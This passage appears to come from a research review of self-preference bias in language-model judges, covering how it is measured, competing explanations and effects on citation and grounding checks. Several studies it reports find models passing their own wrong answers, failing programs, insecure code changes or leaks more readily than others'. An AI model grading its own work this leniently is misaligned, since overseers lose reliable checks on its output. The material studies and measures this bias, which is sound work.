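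Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, twice per pair with the order swapped. Yang and colleagues counted a pick only if the model made the same choice both times. They also ran the test on equal pairs that the judge had no part in writing, naming one answer in each pair as the target. The measure is

bias = rate of picking own answer − rate of picking the target in other models' pairs.

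The second rate is the baseline for a judge with no preference. It can't average more than 50%, because a judge can pick only one answer per pair, and it falls below 50% when verdicts change with the order of the answers.

| Judge | Picks own answer | Picks target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
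| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Some of these results are uninformative because the model could hardly judge at all. When Yang and colleagues gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, Kimi-K2-Thinking chose the better one only 51% of the time. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% right, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. So capable models don't consistently prefer their own work.

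The pairs counted as equal may still have differed in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for a typical answer differed by 0.54 points, about twice the margin that defined a tie, although averaging the two scores removes some of that noise. In a check on deliberately hard cases, three human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 80% of the time. If the two scoring models overrate Claude's answers, then Claude's apparent tendency to underrate its own answers is partly accurate judging.

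The subtraction removes a judge's indecision but not its general taste for a certain style or length, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes that taste too. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and always writes the longest one, picks itself 100% of the time. In other models' pairs it picks the target 50% of the time, because the target is the longer answer in half of them. The measure gives this judge a bias of 50 points even though it ignores who wrote each answer. The number is still useful, because a leaderboard would be just as distorted whatever the cause, but it doesn't identify the cause.

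### One answer, eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid having to match answers by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

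Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own author.

A lower rank is better, so a positive number means that the author placed the answer higher than the others did. The average was +1.22 places out of a possible seven, and it was positive for all eight judges. Ansari and colleagues also report how many rival answers each judge ranked below its own, and the average ranks in this table follow from their figures:

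| Judge | Rivals ranked below own answer | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Win rates alone can mislead because they don't show how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate when judging its own answers, but the other judges also ranked those answers near the top. Both Qwen models had modest win rates, yet they ranked their own answers higher than the panel did. Answer Rank Bias captures this difference, but it has an upper limit. The outside judges already ranked Claude's answers about second, so Claude could move them up by at most one place, and it moved them up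 by almost that much.

Scores and ranks again disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge scores every model strictly, because its own answers can score low and still rank above the others.

The bias hardly changed (+1.26 places) when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria. On 200 questions, they also told the judges which model had written each answer. The bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places, or about 8%, so hiding the names had not been reducing it. In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

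Every judge ranks the same answers, so differences between their rankings can't come from the quality of the answers, but they can come from differences in the judges' knowledge and taste. If GPT-5.6 Sol detected dosing errors that the other seven missed, and avoided them in its own answers, its higher ranking of itself would be justified. A blinded review by physicians was not yet complete when the paper came out, so it is unknown whether Sol's rankings or the panel's were more accurate.

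### Justified and harmful self-preference

Questions with a checkable answer remove the need for a panel. A separate team, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used competition maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To separate good reasons from bad ones, they looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two ratios:

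justified share = times the judge picked its own correct answer ÷ times it picked its own answer

harmful rate = times the judge picked its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer was the wrong one

A judge can have both a high justified share and a high harmful rate. Suppose a judge answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and picks its own answer on 88 of those 90 and on 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Its justified share is 88 / 96, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 8 / 10, or 80%. If a weaker model answers 50 correctly, and picks its own answer on 40 of those and on 20 of the 50 it got wrong, its justified share is only 40 / 60, or 67%, but its harmful rate is also lower, at 20 / 50, or 40%.

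The real models followed this pattern. Better problem-solvers were also better judges and picked their own answers more often, and most of those choices were justified. On maths, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answers were justified, as were 95% of Llama 3.3 70B's. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on the exam questions. The rate of these harmful choices tended to rise with ability on both tests, and more weakly on programming.

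Which ratio matters depends on the use. In leaderboard rankings, a strong model that is rarely wrong has few chances to do harm. The harmful rate matters more when a system checks its own answers before showing them, because the check is meant to catch wrong first answers. The nearest equivalent for a citation judge is its false acceptance rate on its own citations.

### The uncertainty objection

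A high harmful rate may also arise because the judge can't tell which answer is right. The rate covers only questions the judge got wrong, which are the ones it is least equipped to grade. Similarly, someone who can't solve a maths problem often can't tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies therefore mistook many ordinary grading errors for self-preference.

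Their remedy is a control group. For each question the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong, put that model's answer in place of the judge's, and ask the judge to choose again against the same correct answer. On tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" means that the answer was worse than its rival's. What is left is

excess = chance of picking own wrong answer − chance of picking another model's wrong answer.

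Suppose that, on questions it got wrong, a judge picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's equally wrong answer 55% of the time. The 60% figure alone would overstate its self-preference. The judge is mostly bad at these questions, and only the five-point difference could be due to who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen, Wang and colleagues and Chen, Wei and colleagues. They covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, and report three main figures:

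- On average, the control accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, so about a tenth is left.
- In 44% of the experiments, the excess is zero or negative.
- In 50% of the experiments, the result is no longer statistically significant. (The paper's abstract puts the share that stays significant at 51%.)

The 89.6% is a share of the raw rate at which judges pick their own wrong answers, and it is easy to misread as a share of their bias. In the invented example, the raw rate is 60% and the control accounts for 55 of those 60 points, or 92%. If a judge chose by coin toss, its raw rate would be 50% and the control would account for all of it, though few researchers would have called that a 50-point bias.

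Self-preference can be large even when the control accounts for most of the raw rate. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time. The control accounts for 63% of the raw rate, but the judge was still 1.6 times as likely to pick its own wrong answer as another model's. This estimate comes from only about 20 examples, because a strong model gets few problems wrong.

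Finally, the average includes judges for which the control accounts for more than 100%. GPT-4 picked its own inferior news summaries 49% of the time but other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time, an excess of −18 points. Negative excesses like this offset positive ones. On maths, the control accounts for 99% on average, even though two of the eleven judges still had clear excesses of 12 and 20 points.

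### How good is the control?

The control works only if the substitute answer is as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome, so both must lose to the same rival, but one may lose narrowly and the other badly. In the GPT-4 test, the substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to pick them more often and the −18 points are little evidence of modesty.

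Wrong answers to maths and exam questions are easier to match. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and again with substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy. They conclude that their findings hold in both cases. But the estimates for individual judges changed quite a lot. Requiring the same wrong answer raised Llama 3.3 70B's average excess across maths, exam questions and programming from 4 points to 13, and lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 13 to 8.

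A substitute from the judge's own family could also hide some favouritism, if the judge favours other models in that family too. Leaving such substitutes out made little difference.

### What survives

Roytburg and colleagues report that some self-preference remains after the correction. On the exam questions, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant excess, including Llama 3.3 70B at 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B at 19. All three judges tested on translation and on truthfulness also showed a significant excess, from 3 to 12 points.

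The correction also changes which judges look worst. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*, so the two measures can be compared on the same Qwen2.5 judges, all facing Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval:

| Judge size (parameters) | DBG score | Picks own answer when it is worse | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
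| 14 billion | 2.1 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 2.6 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

Almost all of the smallest model's very high DBG score came from guessing. It picked its own worse answers half of the time, and other models' worse answers equally often. The larger judges had low DBG scores because the score is a net figure, like pass-rate drift, so a judge's votes for its own worse answers can be cancelled out by its failures to vote for its own better ones. After accounting for confusion, the larger models favour themselves more, which fits the finding that stronger models are more likely to stand by their answers when wrong. This weakens the case for choosing a large judge to avoid self-preference, although a large judge still makes fewer mistakes overall.

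The objection has less force against some of the other measures. In the equal-quality test, a confused judge is inconsistent about everyone's answers, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of its confusion. In the medical study, a judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average. Random ranking could easily produce the small positive bias of the Qwen models, whose answers the panel placed near the bottom. But it can't explain the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at 1.7, while the panel ranked them at 4.7, already close to the random average.

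Shared beliefs might explain apparent self-preference that random error can't. A model that has learned a false fact will write it and later approve it, in its own answer or anyone else's. Roytburg and colleagues' control counts this as poor judging, because the judge would accept the same error from another model. Answer Rank Bias counts it as self-preference, because the outside judges don't all share the belief. The researchers' disagreement is therefore partly about what "self-preference" should cover.

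The broader quantity is often more useful for choosing a judge. In the earlier example, the judge picks its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 55% of the time. If an unrelated judge, given the same questions, would pick the first judge's wrong answers only 25% of the time, switching to it would lower the rate by 35 percentage points. Authorship accounts for five of those points. Most of the reduction comes from avoiding the first judge's weakness on the questions where its own answers need checking.

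## Recognition, familiarity and authorship labels as causes of self-preference

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them, because it finds their wording familiar, or because the prompt or conversation presents it as the author. The cause affects which judge to choose. If recognition causes the bias, any other model should be free of it, even a closely related one. If familiar wording causes it, a closely related model could give nearly the same verdicts. If a label causes it, the same model may judge fairly in a new session where it isn't told who wrote the answer. Researchers have tested these ideas on summaries, chat answers, code and story ideas, but not on citations, so applying them to a citation judge takes some inference.

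### Training a model to recognise its own text

The case that recognition causes self-preference comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which one was better. Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time.

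They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to pick out their own, which raised accuracy above 90%. The training included nothing about quality, yet the versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. The pattern held when they trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other.

This correlation alone doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A model might rate longer summaries as better and also assume that it writes the better ones. It would then choose the same summary when asked which is better and which is its own, without recognising its own writing. Or its summaries may really be better, so that judging quality helps it identify them.

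Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had improved the models' own summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, and found the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference in these models. They took this as a sign that the training procedure had not created the relationship by itself.

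The second check can also count against the claim that recognition causes self-preference. If a model trained to compare vowels falls on the same line relating recognition scores to self-preference scores, something other than recognition may be moving both. One candidate is confidence, because the scores come from the probabilities a model gives to its answers, and training for recognition made those probabilities more extreme. If a model tends to name the same summary when asked which one it wrote and which one it prefers, greater confidence moves both scores further from the midpoint.

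Results for single summaries are mixed too. The correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 after full training on one collection, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, but not as proof.

### Do models recognise their text or claim the best-looking one?

Later studies cast doubt on whether models recognize their own answers. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Claude Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 50%, so the 30% suggests that GPT-3.5 was picking as its own whichever answer looked better.

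In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. On the longer texts, almost 98% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good prose with those two families.

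The clearest test of what models rely on to recognize their own work used short programs. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out its own solution 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Its solution was longer in 89% of the pairs with DeepSeek-V3 and 33% of the pairs with GPT-5. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. When models saw one solution at a time and had to say whether it was theirs, they scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

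Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, type notes and local variable names, without changing what the programs did. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance level. They had also asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying who wrote each one. The two models that wrote each pair of solutions both judged it, so any shared view of which was better cancelled out. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own code, and that preference disappeared when the style was removed. A classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most of the stripped programs apart, so the code still held clues to its author that the models weren't using.

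Some evidence still favours recognition. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether an output met one criterion, yes or no, which is close to the form of a citation verdict. They divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio above 1 means self-preference. They then split the own outputs by whether the judge identified them as its own:

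| Task | Identified as own | Not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical chat | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The programming result is consistent with recognition, but also with a tendency to label good-looking work as one's own. A judge with that tendency would label polished code as its own and also accept it as correct, so its false acceptances would be concentrated among the outputs it labels as its own. The ratio of 0.72 for the remaining outputs is also consistent with this explanation, since those outputs would be the ones that look worse.

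A model may also react to its own text without being able to identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that this implicit reaction depends partly on an internal signal of how surprising the text is, and that answering a direct question about authorship works differently. A model that can't say whether it wrote a text may therefore still be biased toward it. But if the reaction depends on surprise, this kind of recognition is hard to separate from familiarity.

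### Familiar wording

The usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model is perplexity. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A rewording with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 would have a perplexity of 8, even if it meant the same thing. Because a model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

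Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. They used pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference bias of the eight judges they tested. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

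To look for the cause, they grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six judges they could test this way had preferences that tracked perplexity more closely than people's did. For those four, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often whether or not the judge had written it. If the judges had been favoring answers they recognized as their own, those answers should have won more often.

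The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its developer doesn't release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues added several Llama models, whose judgments also tracked perplexity more closely than people's did. But they had no human votes on answers by those models, so they couldn't compare how each model judged its own answers with how it judged others'. The evidence is also correlational, and low-perplexity answers may be clearer or more accurate in ways that a judge detects and voters miss.

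If familiarity is the cause, the bias should extend to sibling models, because models from one family often share training data and methods and so tend to assign high probability to the same wording. *Who Judges Matters* tested this with four families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. Judges assigned same-family answers an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers, which means the tokens in same-family answers were about twice as likely on average. Answers also got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from other judges.

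Adding likelihood to the statistical model cut the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because a shared style could make text both easier to predict and more appealing.

By the same logic, a judge should favour human prose that resembles what it would have written, and mark down an accurate but unusual sentence. Wataoka and colleagues didn't test this, since all their answers came from models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) offers some indirect evidence by reanalysing an experiment in which five models chose between a description by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

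Żatuchin then tested whether each model preferred its own descriptions more than its general preference for model-written text would predict. The extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data make anything much above 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company with a business interest in the answer, though the data come from other researchers and are public. The result fits a broad version of the familiarity account, in which text from one model is familiar to other models too. It fits less well with a strict version, because a model's own text should be the most familiar to it. Żatuchin didn't measure perplexity, so the difference in familiarity between a model's own text and other models' text may have been small.

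Pombal and colleagues also split their results by perplexity. On medical chats, the self-preference ratio fell from 1.03 for the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity to 0.17 for the quarter with the highest, as the familiarity account predicts. On the other two tasks, the estimates for high-perplexity outputs were too uncertain to show a trend, probably because judges assign high perplexity to few of their own outputs.

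Another experiment took wording out of the comparison. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The models then scored all the selections without being told which model had made each one. Each model's choices showed recognisable patterns, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

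Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. No self-preference remained in the average score.

Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection drew on the same 200 sentences, so their wording differed little. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of familiar choices than of familiar prose, and wording could still cause the bias.

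### Changing only the label

Researchers isolate the effect of believed authorship by keeping the text fixed and changing who the judge is told wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues did this in 2024 by swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. On one of their two collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary with their own label. On the other collection, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

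In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. They then showed each selection to the judge twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". They named no models, so the reputation of a brand couldn't affect the result. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
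|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own" than to those labelled "other". Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored selections higher with the "own" label and lower with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" selections.

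The effect was larger for originality (0.53 points) than for coherence (0.29 points), which concerns whether the elements contradict each other. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, naming the author of each answer slightly reduced self-preference. So labels can shift verdicts, but not in the same direction for every task.

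### Judging one's own earlier turn

A text's position in a conversation can also imply who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking a model to rate the same piece of work. The work appeared in the user's message in a fresh session, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single answer.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each was to be correct. In a fresh session, its ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as its previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in the same answer, mostly because it rated broken fixes higher.

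Other tests found larger shifts. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure changes, and in one setting a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh session, but at 0 after it appeared to have leaked the document. An earlier abstract, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to click it. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

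Telling a model in a fresh session that it had written the code had little effect. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. The conflict with the label study is smaller than it seems, since Chae and colleagues' 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of their scale, and half a point is 5% of a 10-point range. The results differ partly because Chae and colleagues found a consistent direction and the code study didn't. Labels may also affect ratings of stories, which depend on taste, more than ratings of code security.

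Position in the conversation doesn't fully explain the bias either. The bias was usually strongest when the model had written the work itself, and it often vanished when researchers put another model's work in that model's turn. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Models may therefore recognize their own work in some way within a conversation.

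*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how models might recognize their own writing. It reports that models can distinguish text they intended to write from text that researchers inserted in their turn, by comparing the text with their internal activity from before it appeared. Nobody has shown that this process causes models to rate their own writing more generously.

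### Which causes could affect a citation verdict

A citation judge usually reads one sentence beside a source. In a fresh session, it therefore has little to help it recognize its own writing. Most of the cues that models used to recognize their own code, such as length and documentation, have no equivalent in a single sentence. The judge also has no rival sentence for comparison, and models are worst at recognizing their own writing when they see one text at a time.

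Familiarity is harder to rule out as a cause. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), perplexity separated a model's own news summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the calculation included the original prompt. Without the prompt, it did not consistently beat chance for Llama models. A citation judge is between these two conditions, because it often lacks the original question but has a source that the generator may have read.

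Some of the effect of perplexity on a citation verdict would also be legitimate. If a page gives an album's release date as November 1968, a claim with that date is both easy to predict and supported. The risk is that a judge passes an unsupported claim because it is easy to predict for another reason, such as smooth phrasing or a fact the judge learned in training. This could happen with claims from any model or person, but would happen most with those from the judge's own model and its siblings.

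Authorship labels can affect any judge whose prompt mentions the author. A prompt that calls the answer "your draft" could make a judge more lenient, and one that says "another model wrote this" could make an unrelated judge stricter. The shifts in the label study were small, so they would mostly change yes-or-no verdicts in borderline cases. Citations that only partly support a claim are a common borderline case, and they were the main source of disagreement between GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC.

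A model's bias towards its own earlier turn can arise only when it judges the answer in the same conversation that produced it, or in a prompt laid out that way. Systems that draft an answer and then check its citations in the next turn meet this condition, as do systems like Self-RAG, which mark support while writing. Checking the claim against the source in a fresh session avoids this particular problem.

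Ordinary accuracy tests will often miss self-preference, because they give the judge a fixed set of claims and sources that it did not write. Khullar and colleagues warn that such tests can make a model look more reliable than it is when it checks its own work. A judge's error rate on a benchmark may therefore understate how often a chatbot misjudges its own citations when it reviews them before replying.

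## Self-preference when answers are checked against a source

Most of the judges in the last two sections had to decide which answer was better, which depends a lot on taste. A citation judge only has to decide whether a source supports a claim, and the source should settle that. If the judge reads the source carefully, who wrote the claim should hardly matter.

The studies below tested tasks related to citation checking, such as grading a whole answer against a document or checking a program against a test. Their results range from almost no self-preference to a strong bias, with one judge 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. None of the studies directly tested self-preference in judging citations, which would mean comparing how often a judge accepts citations that people had labelled as unsupported when they come from its own answers and when they come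 from unrelated models.

### Grading whole answers against a document

FACTS Grounding is similar to citation checking. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged the answers. An answer failed if even one claim that needed support lacked it.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* gives no breakdown of its finding that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher. It describes the figure as a comparison with other models' outputs, so some of the difference could come from better answers. The published scores allow a fairer comparison. This table shows the percentage of answers that each judge passed, averaged over the public and private prompts:

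| Answers by | Gemini 1.5 Pro judges | GPT-4o judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

The three scores that models gave their own answers average 82.9, and the other six average 80.9. In both averages, each model is the writer for a third of the scores and the judge for a third, so differences in the writers' quality and the judges' strictness largely cancel out. That leaves a self-preference of about 2 points.

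Scores from a single judge are less stable. Claude passed 87.7% of its own answers on the public prompts and ranked itself first of nine models. On the private prompts, it passed 82.2% and ranked itself fourth. GPT-4o ranked itself fifth on the public prompts and third on the private ones.

The same calculation gives a smaller figure for another leaderboard. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, had three models judge one another on 511 tasks, which included summarising articles and answering questions from passages. They counted the responses in which each judge found hallucinations, meaning statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support:

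| Responses by | o3-mini-high judges | Gemini 2.0 Flash judges | Llama 4 Maverick judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. Gemini ranked o3-mini-high slightly ahead of itself, although both other judges ranked Gemini higher. On average, judges found hallucinations in 13.4% of their own responses and 13.8% of the others'.

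The judging method may explain why self-preference is so small here. Tamber and colleagues used a judge called FaithJudge, which sees other models' responses to the same source, with the errors that people marked in them. These examples show the judge what counts as an error for that text. On a set of difficult summaries, they raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) from 69% at best to 84%. A judge that misses fewer errors has fewer chances to overlook its own. But Tamber and colleagues didn't measure self-preference without the examples, so the low figure could also be particular to these three models.

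### What changed in the second version of FACTS Grounding

Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts for the second version but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They don't report a new estimate of self-preference.

They chose the judges and instructions by testing them on 320 answers that people had labelled. The error rates follow from the scores they published:

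| Judge and instructions | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old instructions | 72% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 32% | 27% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 51% | 17% | 76% |

The new instructions made GPT-5 much stricter and lowered its accuracy, but a judge that passed every answer would also have been 79% accurate on this set. Cheng and colleagues used macro-F1, which weights good and bad answers equally, and GPT-5 improved by that measure.

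The changes could reduce self-preference, because a judge that accepts fewer bad answers can accept fewer of its own. They could also increase its effect, because each judge now supplies half of the score instead of a third. If a judge gave its own answers a 3.23-point bonus, its overall score would have risen by 1.1 points in the first version and would rise by 1.6 in the second.

A 1.6-point bonus would matter only between models with similar scores. GPT-5 scored 69.6 for grounding and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1, so removing the bonus from GPT-5's score would still leave it 5.9 points ahead.

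### Self-preference under objective criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears when a criterion is objective. They used 12 models from five families, each as both generator and judge. Two of the three tasks had criteria that a computer program could check. In one, models followed instructions such as "no commas". In the other, they wrote programs for 177 problems, and judges predicted whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The third task used medical conversations and criteria that doctors might reasonably dispute.

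The table gives the self-preference ratios described earlier, which are based on false acceptance rates. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Following instructions | Programming tests | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

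For instruction following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two of them. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 because it failed few instructions.

The ratio of 20 also needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 made few errors, judging 97% of the programming tests correctly. The ratio would be 20 whether it accepted 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models', or 2% and 0.1%. A judge can also become more accurate and more partial to its own output at the same time. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate on the instruction task, with a ratio of 0.98. When Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.56.

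The difficulty of grading some programs explains part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but a large gap remains. Strong programmers make subtler mistakes, so GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

This check can't detect a misunderstanding that only GPT-5 has. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write a program for the wrong task and then approve it for the same reason, while the other judges find the error easily. The results for related models suggest that something like this happens. GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to accept failures by GPT-OSS-120B as those by unrelated models. GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 9) than with its own (6), but a judge that simply favoured its own work would be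 more lenient with its own failures. Shared misreadings explain this result better, though GPT-5's subtler errors could also contribute.

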